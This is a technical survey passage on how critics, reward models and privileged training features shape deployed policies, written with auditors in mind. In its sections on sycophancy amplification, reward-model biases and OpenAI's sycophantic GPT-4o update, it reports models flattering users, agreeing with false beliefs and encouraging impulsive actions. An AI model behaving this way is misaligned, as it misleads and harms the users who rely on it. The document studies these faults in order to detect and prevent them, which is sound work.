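Baisero and Amato tested the theory on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method. In the two called Heaven-Hell, the agent reaches a fork where one side is good and the other bad, and it can learn which is which only by first visiting a priest elsewhere. Only the critic with both history and state led to a policy that solved these tasks. The state-only critic and an ordinary history-only critic both failed. The state-only critic gave identical values at the fork whether or not the agent had visited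 the priest.

The state-only critic did well in one of the other tasks. In the rest it failed, settled on a worse policy, or learned and then collapsed. In Heaven-Hell, the successful critic produced a policy that asks for directions and the ordinary critic did not, even though the two have the same objective in theory.

The harm can also be small. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to chase another using its onboard camera, with 20 runs for each critic. A state-only critic did about as well as the best alternative in an open arena, and only slightly worse in an arena with a wall that could hide the target. What the pursuer saw earlier matters more when there is a wall, because two chases can reach the same state after the pursuer last saw its target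 in different places.

Louette and colleagues also proved that a critic that receives the state can use the policy's own memory instead of a separate record of the whole history. This memory is the set of numbers in which the policy summarizes the past. It would not be enough without the state, because the state determines how the world may develop, while the memory determines how the policy will act. The next memory depends only on the current one, the action and the new observation.

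Training this critic could change the weights that form the memory, which are later deployed, just as training a critic that shares layers with the policy could change those layers. Louette and colleagues prevented this by letting the critic use the memory without passing its training signal back through the memory. In their experiments, a critic that received the state, the current image and the previous action learned nothing useful in either arena. They attribute this to its lack of memory, but the state-only critic worked without memory too.

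### How errors get past the theorem

The theorem describes exact values, but real critics are trained networks and make mistakes. How much harm a mistake does depends on how far the update relies on the critic's own predictions. Using a predicted value in place of rewards that have not yet arrived is called bootstrapping. A common method controls it with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat A^\lambda_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \hat A_{t+l}$$

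where $\hat A_{t+l}$ is the one-step estimate made $l$ steps later. At $\lambda = 0$, only the current one-step estimate remains. At $\lambda = 1$, all the later predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus the critic's prediction at the current step.

With full returns, even a bad critic can only add noise to the update, not bias its average, provided the critic's inputs satisfy Venkatraman and colleagues' condition. The state-only critic in the door example therefore works with full returns. Listening and then opening the correct door returns 0.9, guessing returns 0.5 on average, and the critic subtracts the same number from both, so listening keeps its advantage of 0.4. The error that made the policy stop listening came from using the critic's value of the next state, which did not reflect what the policy had learned.

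Developers still have a reason to bootstrap, because full returns are noisy. Venkatraman and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments. When they lowered it to 0.999888 on one set of reasoning tasks, reward rose significantly with both ordinary and privileged critics. Over an answer of 8,192 tokens, this change cuts the weight of the final reward at the first token to about 40%. The critic's predictions supply the rest, so its errors can then bias the update.

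A critic's accuracy also depends on its size. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training a large language model with a much smaller critic to save memory. A single small critic gave worse results than a full-size one. The developers then combined several small critics to improve the estimates, and cut peak memory by 20%. The critic had no information that the policy lacked, so its weakness came from its limited capacity.

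### What the theory says about learning time

The theorem gives the direction of the average update, but not how many updates training needs or how good the final policy will be. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, derived a limit on how far training can fall short after a finite number of updates. They assume a policy with a fixed rule for updating its memory, and critics that are weighted sums of given features. For the best policy found in $T$ updates, the limit is

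$$(1-\gamma)\min_{t<T}\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{nac}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{inf}} + C\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{actor}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{grad}} + \frac{2\sqrt{6}}{T}\sum_{t<T}\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}^{\pi_t}\Big)$$

- $\pi^*$ is the best policy possible with that memory, and $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ updates.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{nac}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{actor}}$ shrink as training gets longer, and are the same for both kinds of critic.
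- $\varepsilon_{\text{inf}}$ measures what the memory has lost about the state.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}$ is the critic's error at each update. For an ordinary critic it includes an aliasing term.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$ is the part of the advantage that the policy's update cannot reproduce.
- $C$ is large when training rarely visits situations that the best policy would reach.

The aliasing term arises because a limited memory may not distinguish between different histories. Suppose a policy listens at the doors but its memory then loses the result. The full history still implies that the reward is on the left with probability 1, but the memory implies only 0.5. The distance between these two beliefs, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 0.5. Such distances add up over time in both the aliasing term and $\varepsilon_{\text{inf}}$ for an ordinary critic,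 but both terms are zero for a critic that receives the state as well as the memory.

The drawback of a privileged critic is that its $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$ is different and may be larger. When an uninformed policy opens the left door, the action's informed advantage is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the state. The policy's update can depend only on its memory and action, so the best it can do is fit the average, 0, which leaves an error of 0.5. An ordinary critic rates the same action 0, which leaves no error. Comparing worst-case limits favors privileged critics when the policy's memory loses a lot of information, but Lambrechts and colleagues do not claim that the privileged critic does better on every task.

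Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, reached a more pessimistic result about the version of the algorithm that satisfies the unbiasedness theorem. On tasks where observations are reasonably informative about the state, the number of training episodes this version needs in the worst case grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the task, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

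They argue that the algorithm must collect a super-polynomial number of episodes. Finding a good policy for these tasks is known to require a super-polynomial amount of computing, and each round of training does an amount of computing roughly proportional to the number of episodes it collects. Cai and colleagues' alternative does more computing per episode. It estimates how probable each state is given recent observations, averages the critic's values weighted by those probabilities, and updates the policy for every possible short memory at once. It needs only polynomially many episodes, although its computing time still grows slightly faster than a polynomial.

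In the door example, this averaging would replace the updates of +0.5 and −0.5 with zero from the start. Even with an unbiased critic, the policy still has to learn such averages from samples. If training is limited, a developer may deploy the policy before it has learned them.

### Small policies and the data they collect

A critic also influences what the policy experiences during training, because its ratings affect which actions the policy tries again, and those actions affect which situations the policy meets. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) studied this effect with small policies and large critics. Small policies run faster on a robot and tend to be easier to interpret. In the main experiments, the critics were larger than the policies but had no privileged information.

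The team trained policies for simulated bodies with 32%, 5% and 1% of the usual number of weights, while keeping the critics at full size. As the policies shrank, they performed worse and the critics overfitted more. To find out why, the team trained a full-size policy on experience collected by smaller ones, and it did worse when the collector was smaller. The smallest policy generally improved when it trained on the full-size policy's experience. So some of the lost performance came from poor data rather than the small policy's limited capacity.

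The algorithm had two critics and used the lower of their estimates, a common safeguard against overrating actions. With small policies, the estimates became too low and the policies' actions became less varied. When Mastikhina and colleagues used the average or the higher estimate instead, the small policies often recovered much of their performance. In one task, a small policy did better than the full-size policy had done with the lower estimate.

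Low estimates may not be the whole explanation, because several other changes to the critics also raised their estimates but did little for performance. Most of the tests used one algorithm on one family of tasks, and the effect was weaker when the policies worked from images. In a further test, averaging the two critics also helped when two thirds of the policy's inputs were hidden from it but not from the critics. Averaging therefore changed what the deployed policy could do, even though the critics are not deployed and the reward and the policy's design stayed the same.

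### What an auditor can see in the policy

| How the critic influences the policy | Effect | Trace in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error, with full returns | Noisier and slower training | Perhaps weaker performance, but nothing that points to the critic |
| Bootstrapping from a wrong value | A steady push toward or away from certain actions | A habit that tests can reveal, if they include the right situation |
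| Exploration | Little or no training in some situations | Poor behavior there, which ordinary tests may never reach |
| Choice of local optimum | A stable policy that small changes do not improve | A visible habit, but no sign that a better one exists |

The policy that never listens opens the correct door half the time, and an auditor would recognize this as a failure only if they knew that listening would help. An auditor who knew this could make the policy listen once and see which door it opens. If it opens the correct one, it can use what it hears but doesn't choose to listen. But after a long stretch of training without listening, the policy may also have lost the ability to use what it hears, in which case it would guess even after being made to listen.

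The policy's weights may not help much either. Mastikhina and colleagues measured the size of the policies' weights and how many independent features the policies used. Switching from the cautious critic to the average or the higher estimate changed performance a great deal but had little effect on these measures. The same kinds of measures did differ for the critics.

For a state-only critic, the training configuration is more informative than either test because it lists the critic's inputs and the value of $\lambda$. If the inputs omit the history and $\lambda$ is below 1, an auditor knows, before running the policy, to look for situations where the policy should have stopped to gather information.

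## Reward models and the preferences they pass on

A reward model sets the training objective, whereas an exact critic leaves it unchanged. If the reward model gives extra points for flattery, flattery becomes part of the objective, and better training produces more of it.

Annotators usually compare answers in pairs, and developers train the reward model to predict their choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the reward model often starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with an added output layer that produces a single number. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

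$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If one answer scores 1.1 more than another, the formula gives a 75% chance that an annotator picks it. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

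### How far a reward moves a policy

A reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it met in training, so developers rarely maximize its score alone. They subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

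The base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model from which this stage of training starts. The penalty is the KL divergence from the section on distillation, in its reversed form. The number $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. (Rafailov and colleagues use the same letter for its inverse.) The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

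where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To see why, substitute this expression into the objective, which becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose 1% of the base model's answers to a prompt open with a joke, and annotators pick the joking answer three times out of four. The reward model learns a bonus of 1.1 for jokes. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus multiplies the odds of a joke by $e^{1.1}$, or about 3. The odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, so the share of joking answers rises to about 2.9%. With $\beta = 2$, the odds grow ninefold and the share rises to 8.3%, and with $\beta = 4$, it rises to 45%. The reward model is the same each time, so an auditor who measures its bias also needs $\beta$ to estimate the effect on the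 policy.

An auditor could detect a rise in jokes from 1% to 2.9% of answers by comparing the policy with the base model, but only if they thought to count jokes. A standard statistical test would need about 800 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

In practice, answers with the same trait get different scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what happens to a trait in that case. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.) If a share $p$ of the base model's answers have the trait, the share $p_\beta$ after training satisfies

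$$p_\beta - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers with the trait, and $m_0$ is the average over those without it. The trait becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a model that almost never agrees with a false belief changes little.

When training is weak, comparing $m_1$ with $m_0$ amounts to comparing average scores. Strong training gives most of the weight to rare answers with very high scores, which can reverse the result. Suppose half the base model's answers correct the user and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of those score 0 while 10% score 5. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. Under weak training ($\beta = 0.1$), agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 49%, but under strong training ($\beta = 1$), it rises to 85%.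 Someone who inspected only the reward model's average scores would have wrongly predicted a fall in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward scores predict behavior. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The team then sampled several answers to each prompt from a different language model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others, so the average scores had predicted the direction of the change. This experiment selected answers instead of training a policy, although the team also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic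 than it had been before that training. The formulas describe an ideal optimum, which real training only approximates.

### Reading a reward back from two models

Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. An auditor with both models can calculate the ratio of their probabilities for each answer. In the example with $\beta = 1$, joking answers became 2.94 times as probable and other answers 0.98 times as probable. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.08 and −0.02, and their difference is 1.1, which is the bonus for a joke.

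The auditor can compare the rewards of two answers only if they respond to the same prompt, because the constant $c(x)$ is unknown and varies between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two rewards that differ only in this constant produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

They also used the formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on annotators' choices and uses the log-ratio, divided by $\beta$, as the score. A developer who uses DPO has no separate reward model to give an auditor, but can provide the starting model and the preference data.

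The policy alone is not enough to recover the reward. If 2.9% of a policy's answers open with a joke, the base model may have joked 1% of the time and training added a bonus for jokes. The base model may also have joked 2.9% of the time with no bonus, or 8.3% of the time with a penalty that cut the odds to a third.

An auditor with two models may still have the wrong pair, because the formula requires the model from which reinforcement learning started, which is often an intermediate version rather than the published base model. Without $\beta$, the auditor learns the reward only up to an unknown scale. If the developer added several reward signals together, the log-ratio gives only their total.

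The calculation also produces a "reward" when there was none. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used example answers and no reward to fine-tune a small Google Gemma model until it named one of ten words, such as "obedience" or "hierarchy", as the greatest thing ever. When they compared the model before and after fine-tuning, those ten words had the highest implied reward. To get this result, they weighted each log-ratio by how probable the word was in the two models, since raw ratios can be huge for junk words that neither model would output. The method is therefore good at finding what changed between two models, but it does not show that a reward caused the change.

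### Many rewards for one policy

Researchers studied the same problem long before language models as inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding the reward that a given policy maximizes. Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many different rewards fit any such policy. A reward that is always zero fits every policy, because it makes them all equally good.

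A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell had described a whole family of changes that leave the best policy the same, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains over a whole run. This term depends on the start state, not on what the policy does. A developer can therefore reward a robot for getting closer to a door without changing which route is best. Someone who sees only the best route cannot tell whether the developer added this reward.

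*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much of the reward can be inferred from different kinds of policy. A policy that always takes the best action shows only which actions are best, while one that chooses better actions more often, as the regularized optimum does, also shows how much better they are. Even then, the reward is determined only up to potentials and changes that preserve each action's average reward.

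Changes of the second kind can matter when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One reward gives 4 points for either outcome, while another gives 8 for A and 0 for B. Both average 4, so they produce the same policy. If the action always leads to B after deployment, the first reward still gives 4 but the second gives 0, and a policy retrained in the new environment could behave very differently. Skalse and colleagues proved that where the two environments differ, a reward inferred from the policy could have any average value. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action.

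Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that when policies are trained with a regularization term that favors randomness, their reward can be determined by comparing policies trained on it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. An auditor who receives only one finished policy cannot make either comparison.

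An auditor who is judging only the policy being shipped does not need to tell such rewards apart. But developers often reuse a reward to train the next model, and a clean audit of the current model's policy is then weak evidence about the next one.

### What reward models take from their base models

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may carry preferences that no annotator expressed. Christian and colleagues looked for such preferences in ten leading open reward models, six based on Meta's Llama models and four on Gemma. In their method, exhaustive token search, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, several of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores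 to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

To measure this more broadly, the team used 54 versions of the question and limited the scoring to words on a list from psychology. The list separates agency words, such as "success" and "ability", from communion words, such as "family" and "friendship". Half the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. When asked for the best, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst, so the reward models were not simply giving some words higher scores regardless of the question.

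The differences were of medium size, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.67 and 2.33.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities the underlying language models gave these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained. They also calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. In all 21 pairings of models from the two families, this implied reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

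Open reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the team trained its own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and training settings for both.

| Training of the reward model | Preference pairs | Gap between base models |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork data | 77,000 | Narrowed early, then stayed open for the last two thirds of training |
| Unified Feedback data | 13,000 to 106,000 | Shrank with more data; offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more |
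| Same two datasets, with a Qwen model added | Up to 106,000 | Qwen stayed apart from both Llama and Gemma |
| Existing models by other developers | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The last row is not a fair test of data quantity, because those developers used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. The other runs show that identical data can leave different preferences in place, and that 100,000 pairs may be enough for one pair of base models but too few for another. The experiments covered one-word answers and two dimensions of value, and the models in the controlled runs were small.

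Christian and colleagues did not train policies with these reward models, so the last step, from reward model to policy, rests on the formula. The base model supplies $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and it also shapes $r$ if the developer built the reward model from the same family. In that case, the KL penalty preserves the base model's original leaning while the reward strengthens it. If the reward model comes from another family, the policy may instead shift toward values that neither its own pretraining nor the annotators supplied. An auditor could measure this shift in the policy but could not tell from the policy alone that another company's language model was the source.

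### Faults that show up in the scores

Other preferences appear in reward models from several families. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking.

- **Agreement.** The team took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The reward models now favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
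- **Confidence.** All five gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same answers with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained the hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.
- **Length.** An older model favored long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, tended to penalize length and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.
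- **Familiar style.** Scores depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. This explained about 1% of the variation in score rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for individual language models.

Fein and colleagues repaired some of these faults without retraining. To correct the penalty for hedging, they averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct answers, and removed the resulting direction from the activity before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty in all five models. A similar correction worked for length. But when they tried it on agreement with users, the reward models also became less likely to side with users who were right.

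Reward models averaged 70.1% accuracy on a general benchmark both before and after the correction for hedging. A developer who chose a reward model by this benchmark would have seen no sign of the bias. Tests of the finished policy could reveal overconfidence just as well, but fixing it then would require another round of training.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The best-documented case of a reward shaping a deployed model involves a harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

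OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

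The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they clustered in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality's hidden instruction asked for playful language, which could have fully explained the creature words. To investigate further, OpenAI compared answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

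Developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it. The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, so under it this reward would change the policy only on Nerdy prompts. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change learned on some can spread to others. An auditor who computed log-ratios on ordinary prompts would have inferred a reward for goblins there, though OpenAI had never given one.

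The habit also spread through training data, because OpenAI reused answers written by its models as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows a similar loop in an experiment. The researchers made preference data from the answers of a policy with a built-in bias, then trained a reward model on that data. On 1,000 new prompts, with pairs of answers written by another model, the reward model scored the biased answer higher 76.9% of the time, and average scores were 5.84 for biased answers and 5.23 for unbiased ones. If every biased answer had this 0.61 advantage, training with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the odds of bias by about 1.8, and the new policy could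 then generate even more biased data for the next round.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction against using them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, published the instruction on April 28, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. It begins, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

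| What OpenAI learned | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Creature words became more common after GPT-5.1 | Counts of words in ChatGPT's responses |
| They clustered in the Nerdy personality | The same counts, split by personality |
| A particular reward favored them | Answers from training and their scores |
| The habit grew with and without the Nerdy instruction | Samples taken at different points in training |
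| Later training could reinforce it | The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 |

An outsider could have made the first two findings by sampling the public models. Those findings would have suggested that the Nerdy instruction was to blame and that removing the personality would solve the problem. The drop in March would have seemed to confirm this, but GPT-5.5's outputs would then have contradicted it. Only the training records pointed to a reward and a dataset that OpenAI could fix. Outsiders who tested Codex with its new instruction would have seen fewer goblins, even though the model's weights had not changed.

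The case also supports inspecting outputs. OpenAI had the reward scores, but nobody examined them for creature words until users and employees had noticed the habit. The company's evidence for the cause is indirect. It did not report retraining the same model without the reward, or say how large the bonus was. Filtering was possible because the words were easy to search for, which would not be true of a trait that passes through data with no visible connection to it.

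### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had released a more serious fault in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The rollout finished on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

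The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

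Changing the weights in such a mixture can make training favor agreement even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point away from an answer that agrees with the user and the thumbs signal adds 2. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the total is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and training reduces agreement. If its weight falls to 60%, the total becomes −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training increases agreement. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

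| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy |
| A launch test for sycophancy | Did not exist |

The user trial was a weak safeguard against this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. OpenAI knew about both the experts' doubts and the users' approval when it chose to launch.

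An auditor could have caught this fault without any training records, unlike the goblins' origin. The sycophancy was obvious in the model's answers within days, and a test that presented false beliefs to the old and new versions would probably have shown the difference. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems and had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but had not made such a test part of its launch process. The list of reward signals would have been a good reason to run one, because an auditor who read that the update rewarded thumbs-up ratings could have predicted, before seeing any answers, that the model would agree with users more.

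Restoring the old version took about a day and removed the faulty policy, but not the reward that had helped produce it. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow problems of this kind to block a release. It also said, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was refining its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

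## Features used in training and withheld from the finished model

Developers can also attach privileged information to training examples, as well as giving it to a critic. Vapnik and Vashist proposed this in 2009, in *A new learning paradigm: Learning using privileged information*. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct label. They used triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is a further description that the model will not receive in use.

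*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that decides whether a biopsy image shows cancer. For past patients, the hospital has a pathologist's written report on each image. These reports can help train the classifier, but it must work from the image alone during an operation, because surgeons cannot wait for a report.

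A classifier is a simple kind of policy because it makes one decision at a time. This makes it easier to work out how the withheld information affected the finished model.

### SVM+ and the difficulty of each example

Vapnik and Vashist built their method on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and decides by its sign. The labels are +1 and −1. Training tries to put every example on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and charges for any shortfall, known as slack. If a cancerous image (+1) scores 0.3, its slack is 0.7. If it scores −0.5, the classifier gets it wrong and the slack is 1.5. The full objective is

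$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \qquad \text{with } y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1-\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

where $\xi_i$ is the slack of example $i$, $C$ is the price of slack, and the first term keeps the weights small. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, set this beside the new method, SVM+, which calculates the slack from the extra description:

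$$\min_{w,b,w^*,b^*}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|w\|^2 + \gamma\|w^*\|^2\big) + C\sum_i (w^*\cdot x^*_i + b^*)$$

The constraints are the same except that $w^*\cdot x^*_i + b^*$ replaces $\xi_i$. $\gamma$ sets how strongly training favors a simple slack formula.

Suppose a pathologist reported that an image contains abnormal cells of unclear origin. SVM+ can learn that such reports go with high slack, and then it does not distort the boundary to classify this image correctly. Sharmanska and colleagues interpret the method as sorting the training examples into easy and hard ones and concentrating on the easy ones.

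Vapnik and Izmailov expected features available only in training to speed up learning. An ordinary SVM has to estimate a separate slack for every example, so it has more unknowns than examples. Its guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples, compared with $1/n$ when a boundary separates the data perfectly. A guarantee that takes 100,000 examples at the slower rate takes about 320 at the faster one. A teacher who supplied the correct slacks would make the faster rate possible even when the data can't be separated perfectly. Real teachers do not know the slacks, but Vapnik and Izmailov "guess" that a well-chosen description can come close.

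After training, the developer keeps $w$ and $b$ and discards the slack formula. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, proved that an ordinary SVM can always reproduce the result with suitable weights on the training examples. So the pathologist's reports in effect only determine how much each image counts. VIPER's Q-values influence a decision tree in much the same way.

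Features used only in training could do harm that is hard to trace. Suppose one hospital's pathologists write vague reports. SVM+ might treat their images as hard and learn less from them, and the finished classifier would make more mistakes on that hospital's patients. An auditor could find the weakness by testing each hospital separately, but could not trace it to the reports by inspecting $w$ and $b$.

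### A teacher that reads the extra features

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, replaced the slack formula with a teacher. Their method, generalized distillation, has three steps:

1. Train a teacher $f_t$ to predict the labels from the extra features.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for each example, $s_i = \sigma(f_t(x^*_i)/T)$. These are called soft labels.
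3. Train a student on the ordinary features to match both the true labels and the soft ones:

$$f_s = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, $\ell$ measures the mismatch between a label and a prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how much the student imitates the teacher. Raising the temperature $T$ makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme. Scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 88% and 12% at $T=1$, but 62% and 38% at $T=4$.

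Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested the method on four artificial problems with 50 ordinary features and 200 training examples, repeating each 100 times.

| What the teacher received | Teacher's accuracy | Student without teacher | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the true boundary, when some labels were wrong | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The same features as the student, without noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
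| Only the three features that determine the label | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Three relevant features, a different three for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The teacher helped when its information described a rule that the student could apply to its own features. Noise-free features made the teacher much more accurate, but the student could not remove the noise from its own inputs. The student's gain of two points was not statistically significant. In the last problem, the correct rule was too complicated for the student, which could only learn a linear one.

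An averaging argument shows what a teacher can pass on in the long run. Suppose that doctors' reports on images like a certain biopsy fall into two kinds, equally common. The correct probability of cancer is 90% with one kind of report and 30% with the other. A student that cannot see the report does best to answer 60%, the average of the two soft labels. Ordinary training on the true labels also leads to 60%, because that is how often such images turn out to be cancerous. More generally, if the extra features include everything relevant in the ordinary ones,

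$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y=1 \mid x^*) \,\big|\, x\big] = P(y=1 \mid x)$$

With unlimited data, a flexible student trained on a perfect teacher's outputs at $T=1$ averages over the withheld features, so it learns the same predictions as it would from the labels alone. Baisero and Amato's result about exact critics relies on the same kind of averaging.

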